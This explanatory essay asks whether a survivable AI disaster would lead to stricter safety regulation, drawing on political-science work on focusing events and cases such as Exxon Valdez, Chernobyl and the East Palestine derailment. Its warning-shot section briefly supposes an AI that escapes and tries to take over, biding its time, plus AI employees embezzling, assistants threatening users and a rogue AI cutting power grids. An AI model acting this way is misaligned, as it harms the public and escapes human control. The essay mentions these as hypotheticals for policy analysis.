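# Why dramatic AI failures may not lead to stricter safety regulation

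## Why do people expect an AI disaster to bring regulation?

Governments often write safety rules after accidents. Many people who worry about advanced AI expect that a serious but survivable failure would frighten the public, and that governments would then pass the rules they have so far declined to pass. People who believe this may think it reasonable to wait. Political scientists have studied how policy changes after disasters for about four decades, and their findings only partly support the expectation. Some accidents led to stricter rules, some led to looser ones, and many led to no new rules.

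A proverb in industrial safety says that "regulation is written in blood". Schneier on Security's *Robots Are Already Killing People* (2023) gives a historical example, the 1905 Grover Shoe Factory disaster, which led to rules for operating steam boilers safely. People who talk about AI more often cite Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear plant where a reactor exploded in 1986 and spread fallout across Europe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told an Indian summit in February 2026 that only a disaster on that scale could get world leaders to act, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports Russell's account of a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, who did not expect governments to step in before a Chernobyl-scale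 disaster. The executive regarded such a disaster as the best case, because the alternative was that governments would not step in at all.

*AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, thinks an AI Chernobyl is only a matter of time. A few people openly hope for such a disaster. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, quotes John Sherman, a former director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit: "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it."

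### Warning shots

In AI debates, the event that Sherman had in mind is called a “warning shot”, meaning an event short of catastrophe that people expect to convince others of a larger danger. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) rejects the hope for a warning shot and calls that hope AI safety's version of the proverb about blood. The reference page *What is a "warning shot"?* traces the term's first use in writing on AI safety to Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019).

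A year later, in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) defined the term strictly. The event had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, such as officials and AI researchers, who had dismissed existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk that it ends or permanently cripples human civilisation). Kokotajlo's example was an AI system that escapes and tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. Kokotajlo thought this unlikely, because the system would have to be clever enough to frighten people but not clever enough to win, and a system in that narrow range would probably bide its time. One commenter objected that the bar was too high, since even COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about pandemics. The commenter expected many lesser failures, such as AI employees embezzling funds and AI assistants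 threatening their users, and thought these would show most people that there was a serious problem.

People still use the term "warning shot" loosely. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, reserves it for a global catastrophe and uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, including a persuasive book. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists six overlapping terms.

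Kokotajlo's definition also has a logical problem, because it includes the event's effect. The writer Gwern, whom a reader quotes in the comments on Elmore's essay, says that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an event counts as a warning shot only when it persuades people, then warning shots persuade people by definition, and nobody can use that to predict the effect of the next accident. A useful prediction has to describe the event separately from its effects.

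### What makes a focusing event

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, uncommon, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. John Kingdon introduced the term in the 1980s for disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland of North Carolina State University narrowed it to disasters. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, restates the criteria for a focusing event and revises some of the theory built on them.

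Birkland describes a focusing event as one that happens suddenly, at an identifiable time and place, unlike a trend. It is rare, and events that become frequent may stop working as focusing events. It does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular community, either the people of one area or people with a common interest. Elites and the mass public learn of the event at the same time, which makes the issue hard to contain.

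Two AI examples show how the criteria sort events. The first is a hypothetical from The Option Space, in which a rogue AI system shuts down electricity grids in several countries for a week. The second is a gradual increase in fraud committed with AI tools.

| Criterion | Week-long blackout | Slow rise in AI fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | No; it has no date |
| Rare | Yes | No; cases occur daily |
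| Harmful, or suggests greater harm | Yes | Yes |
| Falls on a particular community | Yes; the people without power | Weakly; the victims live far apart and rarely know of one another |
| Public and officials learn together | Yes, of the blackout; perhaps not of its cause | No; banks and police see it first, in their figures |

The fraud might well cost more than the blackout and still fail the test. Birkland notes the same pattern in transport. Flying is statistically safer than driving, but aviation is more prone to focusing events because an air crash kills many people in one place on one day. A slow harm can still reach officials through statistics such as crime rates, which Kingdon calls indicators, but it lacks a moment to which everyone reacts. The 2026 post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* calls this "frog boiling", because people get used to each new normal.

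None of the criteria requires people to know what caused the disaster. This matters little when an oil tanker runs aground, because the cause of the spill is obvious. But in the blackout, millions of people would know at once that the power was off, while investigators might need weeks to establish that an AI system had switched it off.

Even an event that meets every criterion is only what Birkland calls a potential focusing event. Researchers can tell how much attention it drew only by watching the aftermath, and Birkland's work allows two years for that. By that measure, the effects of the AI incidents of 2026 will not be fully visible until 2028.

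### Three streams and a window

The effect of a focusing event depends heavily on what was already happening in politics. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy, and concluded that policymaking consists of three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, people argue over which conditions deserve the government's attention. In the proposals stream (Kingdon's "policy" stream), specialists develop solutions, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes the public mood, changes of government and pressure from interest groups. A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Somebody still has to join the three, and Kingdon calls such people policy entrepreneurs.

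A disaster mostly supplies the first stream, and the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how much then depends on the second. The USA Patriot Act, which widened the government's powers to investigate and prosecute terrorism, became law within weeks. According to Birkland, the political right had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years, and the commission that investigated the attacks began work only a year later. Congress wanted to act, so it passed proposals that were already available without waiting to find out what had gone wrong.

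A policy window for AI has already opened once without a disaster. The Option Space applies Kingdon's scheme to the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, a chatbot that gained 100 million users in two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters on AI risk, European lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries founded AI safety institutes. International results were weaker, with the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain producing only non-binding declarations.

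The people who try to use a policy window, or to stop others from using it, often belong to an advocacy coalition, a lasting alliance of officials, firms, experts and campaigners who share beliefs about a policy field and act together. These coalitions exist before the event and tend to interpret it through beliefs they already hold. Birkland observes that defenders of the status quo need only hold out until the pressure to "do something" eases and the costs of acting become apparent.

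### Attention is not regulation

A disaster can lead to agenda change or policy change, which are easy to confuse. Agenda change is an increase in the attention officials give a problem, which researchers measure by counting things such as hearings, witnesses, speeches and bills introduced. Policy change is a law, rule or binding decision that a government adopts. A firm's voluntary promise to follow safety practices, which it can break without legal penalty, does not count as policy change.

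There is good evidence that disasters change the political agenda, but much less that they change policy. Birkland's early models measured how much the agenda grew after an event, not the content of the debate. The later paper says there is "no guarantee" of any policy change. When laws do follow, they may cover only a small part of what people discussed. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, politicians and journalists blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress passed harsher penalties for school shooters and funded school security, which were among the few things it was able and willing to do.

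Policy can also tighten, adding to the duties of those who create a risk, or loosen, removing some of those duties. If the duties stay the same, the outcome is no change, even if officials hold hearings or spend money on protection. An outcome can also be mixed. For example, a federal law might require AI companies to report accidents but also override stricter state laws, which is called preemption.

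### The hopeful argument in six steps

People who expect an AI disaster to bring regulation argue that many policymakers see AI risk as abstract, or even as science fiction. Actual harm would make the risk concrete and create enough urgency to overcome the political obstacles. They can point to Chernobyl. The Option Space recounts that governments agreed to two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months of the disaster. But six things have to happen for an AI accident to lead to a lasting safety rule.

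1. People notice the event.
2. They attribute it to AI.
3. They read it as a sign of a general danger, and not as one firm's mistake.
4. A safety rule is at hand.
5. Those in power want it.
6. The rule survives drafting, the courts and the next government.

How much attention a failure gets depends less on its technical severity than one might think. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* compares two cyberattacks. In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and hardly anyone outside the security field remembers it. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's control systems, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

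AI compares worst with nuclear power on attribution, since investigators can trace fallout back to a reactor. Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients in different hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, some relatives suspect murder, and much of the public has lost interest by the time an investigation finds the cause. The public can also believe more than the facts support, which would strengthen the case for expecting a disaster to bring regulation. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that contributed to Europe's restrictions on genetically modified organisms, although it rates the disease's relevance to them as low.

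Even if everyone agrees that AI was involved, the third step can fail because the same facts can support different lessons. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the hypothetical example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon. AI laboratories could respond that the danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. Rival groups have already drawn conflicting lessons from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

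The fourth and fifth steps are Kingdon's other two streams, policy and politics. If no safety rule is ready, some other proposal will probably pass while the window is open, as the Patriot Act did. Officials may also have reasons to want more AI after an attack. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that an AI-enabled attack by a hostile state would probably come during a wider crisis, in which the public would be angry at that state rather than at the technology. At the sixth step, lobbyists can weaken a bill in committee, a judge can strike down the law, and a new administration can repeal it or stop enforcing it.

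A lasting rule can be unlikely even if each step toward it is likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all six happen is then about 12%. For even odds of a lasting rule, each step would need a chance of about 89%.

These figures are too simple because the steps are not really independent. A very large disaster is easier to notice and also puts more pressure on politicians. If every step had a 90% chance in half of all accidents and a 50% chance in the other half, the average for each step would still be 70%, but the chance of completing the chain would be about 27%. That is more than twice as high, and nearly all of it comes from the first kind of accident. In other cases, the same fact makes one step more likely and another less likely. Clear evidence against one company's model makes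 the accident easier to attribute, but also makes it easier to call the accident that company's mistake. The steps can also happen in a different order. A campaign that spends years explaining a proposed rule also teaches people how to interpret an accident before it happens.

If five separate accidents each have a 12% chance of leading to a lasting rule, the chance that at least one does is about 47%, again assuming independence. Kingdon thought that two disasters close together could look like a trend where one would look like a fluke, which would make the second more likely to lead to a rule. If people gradually got used to accidents, later ones would be less likely to do so.

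An AI disaster that doesn't lead to stricter safety rules can still lead to looser ones. If nobody connects the accident with AI, the rules will probably stay the same. But if people do make the connection and accept that the remedy is to build defensive AI faster, officials may conclude that the existing safety rules are in the way and loosen them.

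## When do accidents lead to stricter rules?

In the best-known cases where an accident led to stricter rules, someone had usually already drafted the rules or built an institution that could draft them quickly. The accident then created pressure that years of argument had not. But well-known cases are a poor guide to how often accidents have any effect.

### Four kinds of disaster

Birkland compared US earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters draw much more official attention than others. A later lecture by Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, sets out the model behind this comparison, in which agenda change results from five things: the amount of media coverage, the death and damage the event caused, how widely its effects spread, how many people spoke up about the problem, and their attitude to existing policy.

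The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, because ideas about policy played a larger part in debates on earthquakes. In testimony to Congress, witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake or hurricane talked mostly about disaster relief. When no particular event was under discussion, hurricane witnesses still talked about relief, but earthquake witnesses talked about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme to limit the damage from future earthquakes, so they had a policy to ask for even in years without a major earthquake.

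This community took decades to form. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, people promoting the region denied the danger, but scientists founded the Seismological Society of America the same year. The promoters denied the danger again after the 1925 Santa Barbara earthquake. Denial was harder after the 1933 Long Beach earthquake, which did heavy damage in the Los Angeles area, and California passed the Field Act, which required stronger school buildings. Structural engineering then grew into its own discipline. After the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, California passed laws on hospitals and on mapping earthquake hazards, and in 1977 Congress created the national programme that scientists and a few allies in Washington had pressed for. By the 1980s the specialists could use other countries' disasters to make the case for laws at home. Birkland links two Californian laws of 1986 to the 1985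 Mexico City earthquake.

Birkland found only one hurricane with a comparable influence on state policy, Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992. Andrew exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes, and Florida changed both its code and how it enforced it. Congress created a federal programme on wind damage only in 2004, modelling it on the earthquake programme it had created 27 years earlier.

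The experts were only part of the reason for this difference. People dread earthquakes more because nobody can forecast them, whereas hurricane warnings give people time to prepare and leave. Large earthquakes kept striking one state, while the effects of hurricanes were scattered. Protection against earthquakes depends mostly on engineering, while protection against hurricanes often means restricting where people may build, which is unpopular. A comparison of only two fields can't show how much each of these factors mattered.

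Natural disasters also have few organised opponents. Birkland calls the field a "policy without publics", meaning that technical experts have to push for it because few other people take an interest. For industrial accidents, by contrast, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that some groups try to expand the issue after an event while others try to contain it, and that the result depends on how the people in the field are organised as well as on the event. Public anger at the visible damage from an oil spill could overcome a deadlock in Congress. Nuclear accidents entered a debate that was already polarised, and their effects were harder to see, so the results of Three Mile Island in 1979 were less concrete. A field can therefore have many organised experts and campaigners and still not change, if they are organised against each other.

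Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster*, uses cases from aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes to examine what turns attention into new policy. Birkland lists four conditions: media attention, an event that matters to a large part of the public, advocacy groups for the issue, and existing policy ideas. A disaster can create the first two, but people have to organize the groups and develop the ideas beforehand.

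### The Exxon Valdez

On 24 March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Seventeen months later President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act. According to Birkland, public outrage at the spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock over legislation on cleaning up oil spills.

Congress had therefore been arguing over the rules since the mid-1970s. Much of the dispute was about whether federal law should preempt stricter state liability laws, which the House of Representatives wanted and the Senate would not accept. Oil and shipping companies sided with the House because they wanted a single set of limits on what they might have to pay.

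An earlier large spill had also happened when a bill was ready, but it didn't break this deadlock. In December 1976 the tanker *Argo Merchant* broke up off Massachusetts and released more than 7 million gallons of fuel oil, but the wind carried the oil out to sea. The oil from the *Exxon Valdez* came ashore, where television crews could film dying birds and sea otters. More tankers had accidents in American waters over the following year, which kept the subject in the news while Congress worked on the bill.

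The immediate cause was obvious, but people still argued over the blame. Birkland lists three explanations that circulated after the spill: an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. The argument hardly delayed the bill, probably because its main provisions, which set out who must pay for a spill and who must prepare for one, made sense under all three explanations.

The final Act required oil companies to plan for spills and new tankers to have double hulls. It also let states keep their stricter liability laws, so the industry lost on the point that had blocked earlier bills. Of the cases here, this one best supports the idea that a disaster can defeat an industry's opposition. But when the spill happened, both chambers already understood the dispute well and had been revising their bills for years.

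### The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

People often tell the history of the 1938 US drug law as a simple story of poisoning and reform. In its history of the poisoning deaths, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes that they "led to the passage" of the law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call this kind of account the tragedy narrative of regulation, in which a dramatic event stirs public opinion and elected officials respond with rules. It competes with capture theory, which holds that regulators come to serve the firms they regulate. Carpenter and Sin observe that scholars treat the link between crises and new laws as common knowledge.

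The bill was more than four years old when the deaths occurred. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, had assembled a group of officials and lawyers to draft a replacement for the weak food and drug law of 1906, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced their draft in June 1933. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, which Cavers, one of the drafters, wrote soon after the law passed, describes five years of committee work in which the main danger was that Congress would pass a law without the important parts.

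According to Cavers, the affected industries didn't expect to prevent a law. They depended on consumers' goodwill, and defeating the law might have convinced the public that the industries had something to fear from regulation. It would also have led to another campaign, so they aimed for a narrow law that the public would accept as adequate. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. They also wanted the Federal Trade Commission to keep control of advertising, because the commission could do little more than order a firm to stop. Apple growers, who worried about limits on pesticide residues, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's scientific findings.

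In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling sulfanilamide, a new and valuable drug against infections, as a liquid dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company's pharmacist checked the mixture for appearance, flavour and fragrance, but animal tests or a look at the published literature would have shown that the solvent was deadly. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995), a medical history, puts the number of deaths at 105. The FDA recovered almost all of the 240 gallons on the market, but its only legal ground for doing so was that the label was false, because "elixir" properly meant a solution in alcohol and the product contained none.

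The cause was clear within weeks, but the trade press still argued about who was responsible. The American Institute of the History of Pharmacy describes an article in *American Druggist* pointing out that a physician, not a pharmacist, had prescribed the drug. Another journal blamed the manufacturer and defended sulfanilamide itself, but nobody could plausibly deny that a company had sold an untested poison as medicine.

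The deaths led Congress to require companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before selling it, which the law's drafters had not proposed. Cavers thought the disaster might well have happened even under the 1933 bill, which would have made dangerous drugs easier to seize but did not require anyone to show beforehand that a drug was safe. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman introduced bills to close this gap, and Chapman's version went into the main bill. The requirement took effect as soon as President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938, while most of the law took effect a year later.

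The deaths seem to have had much less effect on the older disputes. In January 1938, a few months after the poisonings, the House voted 107 to 10 for a bill that left food and drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, and the Senate agreed in March. In June the House passed the food and drug bill with court-review provisions that gave the apple growers part of what they wanted, though negotiators from the two chambers later softened those provisions. The industries would probably have lost more of these votes if public outrage had been driving the whole law.

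The public also seems to have paid little attention to the bill. Cavers found only one front-page story about it in the *New York Times* in five years, and that story was about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Between disasters, the pressure came from a smaller group, mainly national women's organisations, which Cavers praises for their persistence. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, an address published by the Food and Drug Law Institute, also presents them as critical to saving the consumer protections.

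Cavers, a participant who admitted to not being neutral, believed there was seldom reason to doubt that some new law would pass. Even so, that law could have been much weaker or taken several more years, since versions of the bill had already failed in two Congresses. The deaths almost certainly explain the rule on new drugs and probably explain part of the timing. They explain much less of the rest of the law, whose contents came from five years of bargaining.

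### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The Soviet government tried to conceal the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet government admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. By September, governments had adopted two conventions. One requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders, and the other arranges for states to help one another after such an accident.

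The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade the two sides in the Cold War to join a new forum. The agency employed both nuclear experts and lawyers who could draft treaties, and it had already published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985. By comparison, governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though that treaty was far larger.

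Although radiation is invisible, the effects of the Chernobyl accident were easy to see. The authorities moved about 116,000 people at first, and farmers in several countries lost produce. Soviet concealment also made a gap in the rules obvious. No binding treaty required the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours, so Sweden learned of the accident from its own instruments.

The nuclear industry had little reason to resist the two conventions, because they placed duties on governments and did not require plant operators to change their reactors. Operators set up their own association to inspect one another's plants, modeled on one that American companies had founded after Three Mile Island. Governments did not adopt a binding treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. Chernobyl is therefore a better example of a disaster that led to quick international agreement than of one that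 tightened the rules on the people who create the risk.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, and the IAEA had 25 more years of experience by then. Yet the international response was a non-binding action plan. Most of the damage on land was in Japan, so other governments had less at stake. A treaty also already required countries to warn their neighbours. The remaining issue was mostly how governments supervise their own plants, and they are reluctant to hand that supervision to an international body.

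After the Fukushima accident, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012 and adopted tougher standards for reactors the next year. Fukushima therefore counts as a case where an accident led to stricter rules if we look at Japanese law, but not if we look only at treaties.

### The ozone hole

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful test of whether preparation matters more than shock, because much of the preparation came before the shock. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Chemical companies lobbied against restrictions for about a decade. The United States still banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978, without a disaster to prompt it. In March 1985 governments signed a framework treaty under the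 UN Environment Programme that committed them to cooperate but set no limits on the gases.

Two months later, British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The "ozone hole" gave the public a simple picture of a problem that had existed mainly in chemists' models. In September 1987 governments agreed to binding cuts in ozone-depleting substances under the Montreal Protocol. Every country has since ratified the Protocol, and the world has phased out 98% of these substances compared with 1990.

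By then the politics had also changed. DuPont, a leading CFC producer, had substitutes it could expect to sell at a profit and came to support controls. The Reagan administration, which generally disliked regulation, backed a strong treaty. The treaty was also easier to accept because governments could begin with moderate cuts and deepen them later.

Before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered, preparation had produced only a few national restrictions and a treaty that set no limits on CFCs. Binding international cuts came only after the discovery, which suggests that the shock helped bring them about. But a similar discovery in 1975 would have found no treaty to build on and a chemical industry that was still opposed, and it is hard to see how it could have led to an agreement in two years. The case also complicates the idea that the cause of a shock must be certain before it leads to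 stricter rules. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole, but the broader theory that CFCs deplete ozone was strong enough that governments were willing to act on it.

### Conditions for a stricter rule

| Case | Ready beforehand | Visible harm | Clear cause | What the industry wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exxon Valdez* | Bills debated for 14 years | Oil on shores, dead wildlife | Yes, though blame was disputed | Limits on liability that overrode state law | Strict federal law; state laws kept |
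| Elixir Sulfanilamide | A bill before Congress since 1933 | More than 100 deaths | Yes | A narrow law | Broad law, with a new safety check |
| Chernobyl | IAEA and voluntary guidelines | Evacuations, fallout abroad | Yes, after concealment | Little at stake in the conventions | Two binding conventions |
| Fukushima | IAEA and existing conventions | Severe, mostly in Japan | Yes | To keep safety rules national | Non-binding plan; stricter rules in Japan |
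| Ozone hole | Framework treaty | A striking image, little direct harm | Partly | Controls, once substitutes were near | Binding cuts |

Every binding result in the table drew on an existing text or institution. Fukushima had one too, so preparation is not enough on its own. It also matters whether the accident exposes a particular gap that the available rule would fill. The Elixir deaths showed that no rule required new drugs to be tested, and Chernobyl showed that no rule required a country to warn its neighbours. In both cases a short, specific rule addressed the problem, and an existing bill or agency could take it up at once.

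New rules didn't need enthusiastic support from industry. DuPont stood to gain, drug makers preferred a mild law to an endless campaign, and nuclear operators faced few new duties. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was the only case in which an industry clearly lost on a point it had defended for years, so it is risky to assume that a disaster will overcome united opposition from firms with a great deal to lose.

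These conditions help to explain whether a rule passes, but a rule can pass without addressing what went wrong. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, gives the reorganisation after 11 September 2001 as an example. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well, and the attacks pointed to failures elsewhere, such as in intelligence. But Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into a new Department of Homeland Security. In Birkland's view, the new emphasis on terrorism weakened the country's ability to deal with natural disasters, as Hurricane Katrina showed in 2005. The Bush administration had already contributed to the problem before the attacks by dropping a programme that helped communities reduce disaster damage. Still, the attacks gave officials a justification for largely unrelated changes.

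### Famous successes

All of these cases are famous, most of them because something changed afterward. This makes accidents seem more likely to lead to stricter rules than they are. Suppose 100 accidents occur and 12 lead to lasting rules. If historians write about ten of those 12 but only five of the other 88, a reader will see rules follow in ten cases out of 15 and think the rate is 67% when it is actually 12%.

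Studying only the successes can also mislead people about the conditions for success. Suppose all 12 successes had a bill ready, but so did 48 of the failures. A ready bill would then be followed by a lasting rule only one time in five. Someone who looked only at the successes would find a bill every time and might conclude that drafting one nearly guarantees a lasting rule.

*Policy Shock* is a large comparative study of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed a crisis. They wanted to study how regulation changes after a crisis, not how often it does. They add that some crises produced no significant change, and suggest mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes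 Katrina and Sandy as possible examples. Some rules also arrive without a crisis, such as the US programme against acid rain in 1990.

After Katrina, Congress passed a law in 2006 that returned some functions to the emergency agency, as Birkland notes. Whether Katrina belongs among the successes or the failures depends on whether one thinks this law was significant.

Birkland's record of earthquake laws links the national programme of 1977 partly to the Alaska earthquake of 1964. The link is plausible, because the Alaska earthquake led to a large scientific study and the first ideas for a national policy. But if researchers allow a gap of thirteen years between an event and a law, then in a place with frequent earthquakes they will find one before almost any law, whether or not it contributed to that law.

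A better method is to list all the events in a field, including the ones that led nowhere, then see what followed. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018) does something close to this for business, using accounting scandals and regulations in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015 to examine which tended to come first. Over long periods, scandals tended to precede regulation, so the usual story is not just an effect of picking memorable cases. Regulation also tended to precede further scandals, perhaps because new rules create new ways to break them.

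The result may not carry over to industrial accidents, because a leak, unlike a fraud, may have no culprit. Misconduct also becomes a scandal only when it attracts attention, so a study of scandals leaves out the frauds that nobody noticed or cared about. It still can't show how often a harmful event leads to a rule.

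## Why do some disasters change nothing?

For decades, US coal mine disasters seemed to lead to new safety laws. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Two Years After Upper Big Branch Disaster, Where Are the Reforms?* lists laws passed in 1969 after an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1977 after explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky, and in 2006 after an explosion at the Sago mine in West Virginia. Then in April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, also in West Virginia, killed 29 miners. It was the worst US mine disaster in 40 years, but Congress passed no new mine safety law.

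Congress also passed no drilling safety law after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and no rail safety law after a toxic derailment in Ohio in 2023. Regulators or companies did change their practices in some of these cases, so people who say a disaster changed nothing often mean only that the legislature passed no law.

### A crowded agenda

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. According to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*, 38 cars left the track, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, officials chose to release and burn the toxic chemicals in five tank cars, which sent a dark cloud over the town.

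The accident exposed a specific gap in the rules. The train had passed three trackside heat detectors, and each reading was higher than the last, but company policy didn't require the crew to stop until it was too late. *The Railway Safety Act of 2026*, from the Senate Commerce Committee, points out that no federal rule required railways to install the detectors or to stop a train when one gave a warning.

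Members of both parties introduced a Railway Safety Act within weeks, and a Senate committee approved it in May 2023. By September, the House version had enough Republican cosponsors to pass if every Democrat supported it, according to the *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* from Congressman Chris Deluzio's office. Neither chamber held a final vote before that Congress ended in January 2025. The derailment had put rail safety on Congress's agenda and led to many hearings, but it had not produced a new law. The sponsors introduced the bill again in 2025 and 2026.

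The bill got further in 2026, when a House committee voted 54 to 11 on 21 May to add it to the highway bill, which renews federal transport programmes. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reports that President Trump endorsed the measure that week while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. In July the administration asked the Senate to attach it to either the full highway bill or a short extension of the existing programmes. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the Senate committees involved, leaned against adding it to an extension.

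Congress then passed an extension that runs until 11 December. The full House had not debated the highway bill by early November, and Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, judged that a debate was unlikely before a new Congress arrived in January. Transport groups were lobbying over the next extension on 2 December, according to Wood (2026), in *Division J Coalition Urges Congress to Restore Guaranteed Transportation Funding*. The Railway Safety Act had therefore still not become law almost four years after the derailment.

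Fading attention explains only part of this delay. Emilia Sykes, an Ohio Democrat who worked on a 2025 version of the bill, blames the strength of the rail lobby and a lack of will in the White House. *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety* (Spence, 2026) reports that the industry spent more than $33 million on lobbying in 2025. The industry also had a reasonable argument against requiring at least two crew members on a train, since the train that derailed had three and federal investigators did not fault them. Unlike the rule on heat detectors, which addressed what went wrong in East Palestine, the crew rule was a long-standing union demand. Including it brought the unions' support but gave the railways another reason to fight the whole bill.

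Public attention might have mattered most for how high a priority Congress gave the bill. Congressional leaders have limited time for debates and votes, and they can leave a popular bill waiting for years if nobody punishes them for it. When the bill advanced in 2026, a coming election seems to have helped more than the memory of the derailment.

One case can't separate the effect of attention from the effect of lobbying. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, by Eisensee and Strömberg, isolates the effect of attention by comparing the US response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Disasters that coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, were less likely to receive relief than those that did not, even though the timing of the Olympics has nothing to do with how much help victims need. Eisensee and Strömberg concluded that the other news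 had pushed these disasters out of the media.

*The Olympics Make You Care Less About Milwaukee*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reports that a disaster needed six times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief when competing news was heaviest as when it was lightest. The study measured relief, which officials can approve quickly and few people oppose. A safety law needs months or years of attention and has organised opponents, so competing news might matter even more, but the study didn't test that.

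Mine safety offers a closer comparison. A 2011 paper described in The New Republic's *Upper Big Branch Officials Are Facing Criminal Charges* found no significant change in how the federal mine safety agency behaved after a little-publicised disaster shortly after 11 September 2001, but substantial changes after the Sago explosion in 2006. The earlier disaster was presumably the one at the Jim Walter mine in Alabama, which killed 13 people. The company faced $435,000 in fines but paid $5,000, according to the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats' *Jim Walter Mine Tragedy*.

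Sago killed 12 miners, so the death tolls were almost the same, and George W. Bush was president both times. The difference in publicity could therefore plausibly explain the difference in response. But two more mine disasters followed Sago the same year, one within three weeks (Caruana, *Sago mine disaster anniversary prompts calls for rescue readiness*). The agency may have been responding to a series of accidents rather than to one well-publicised explosion.

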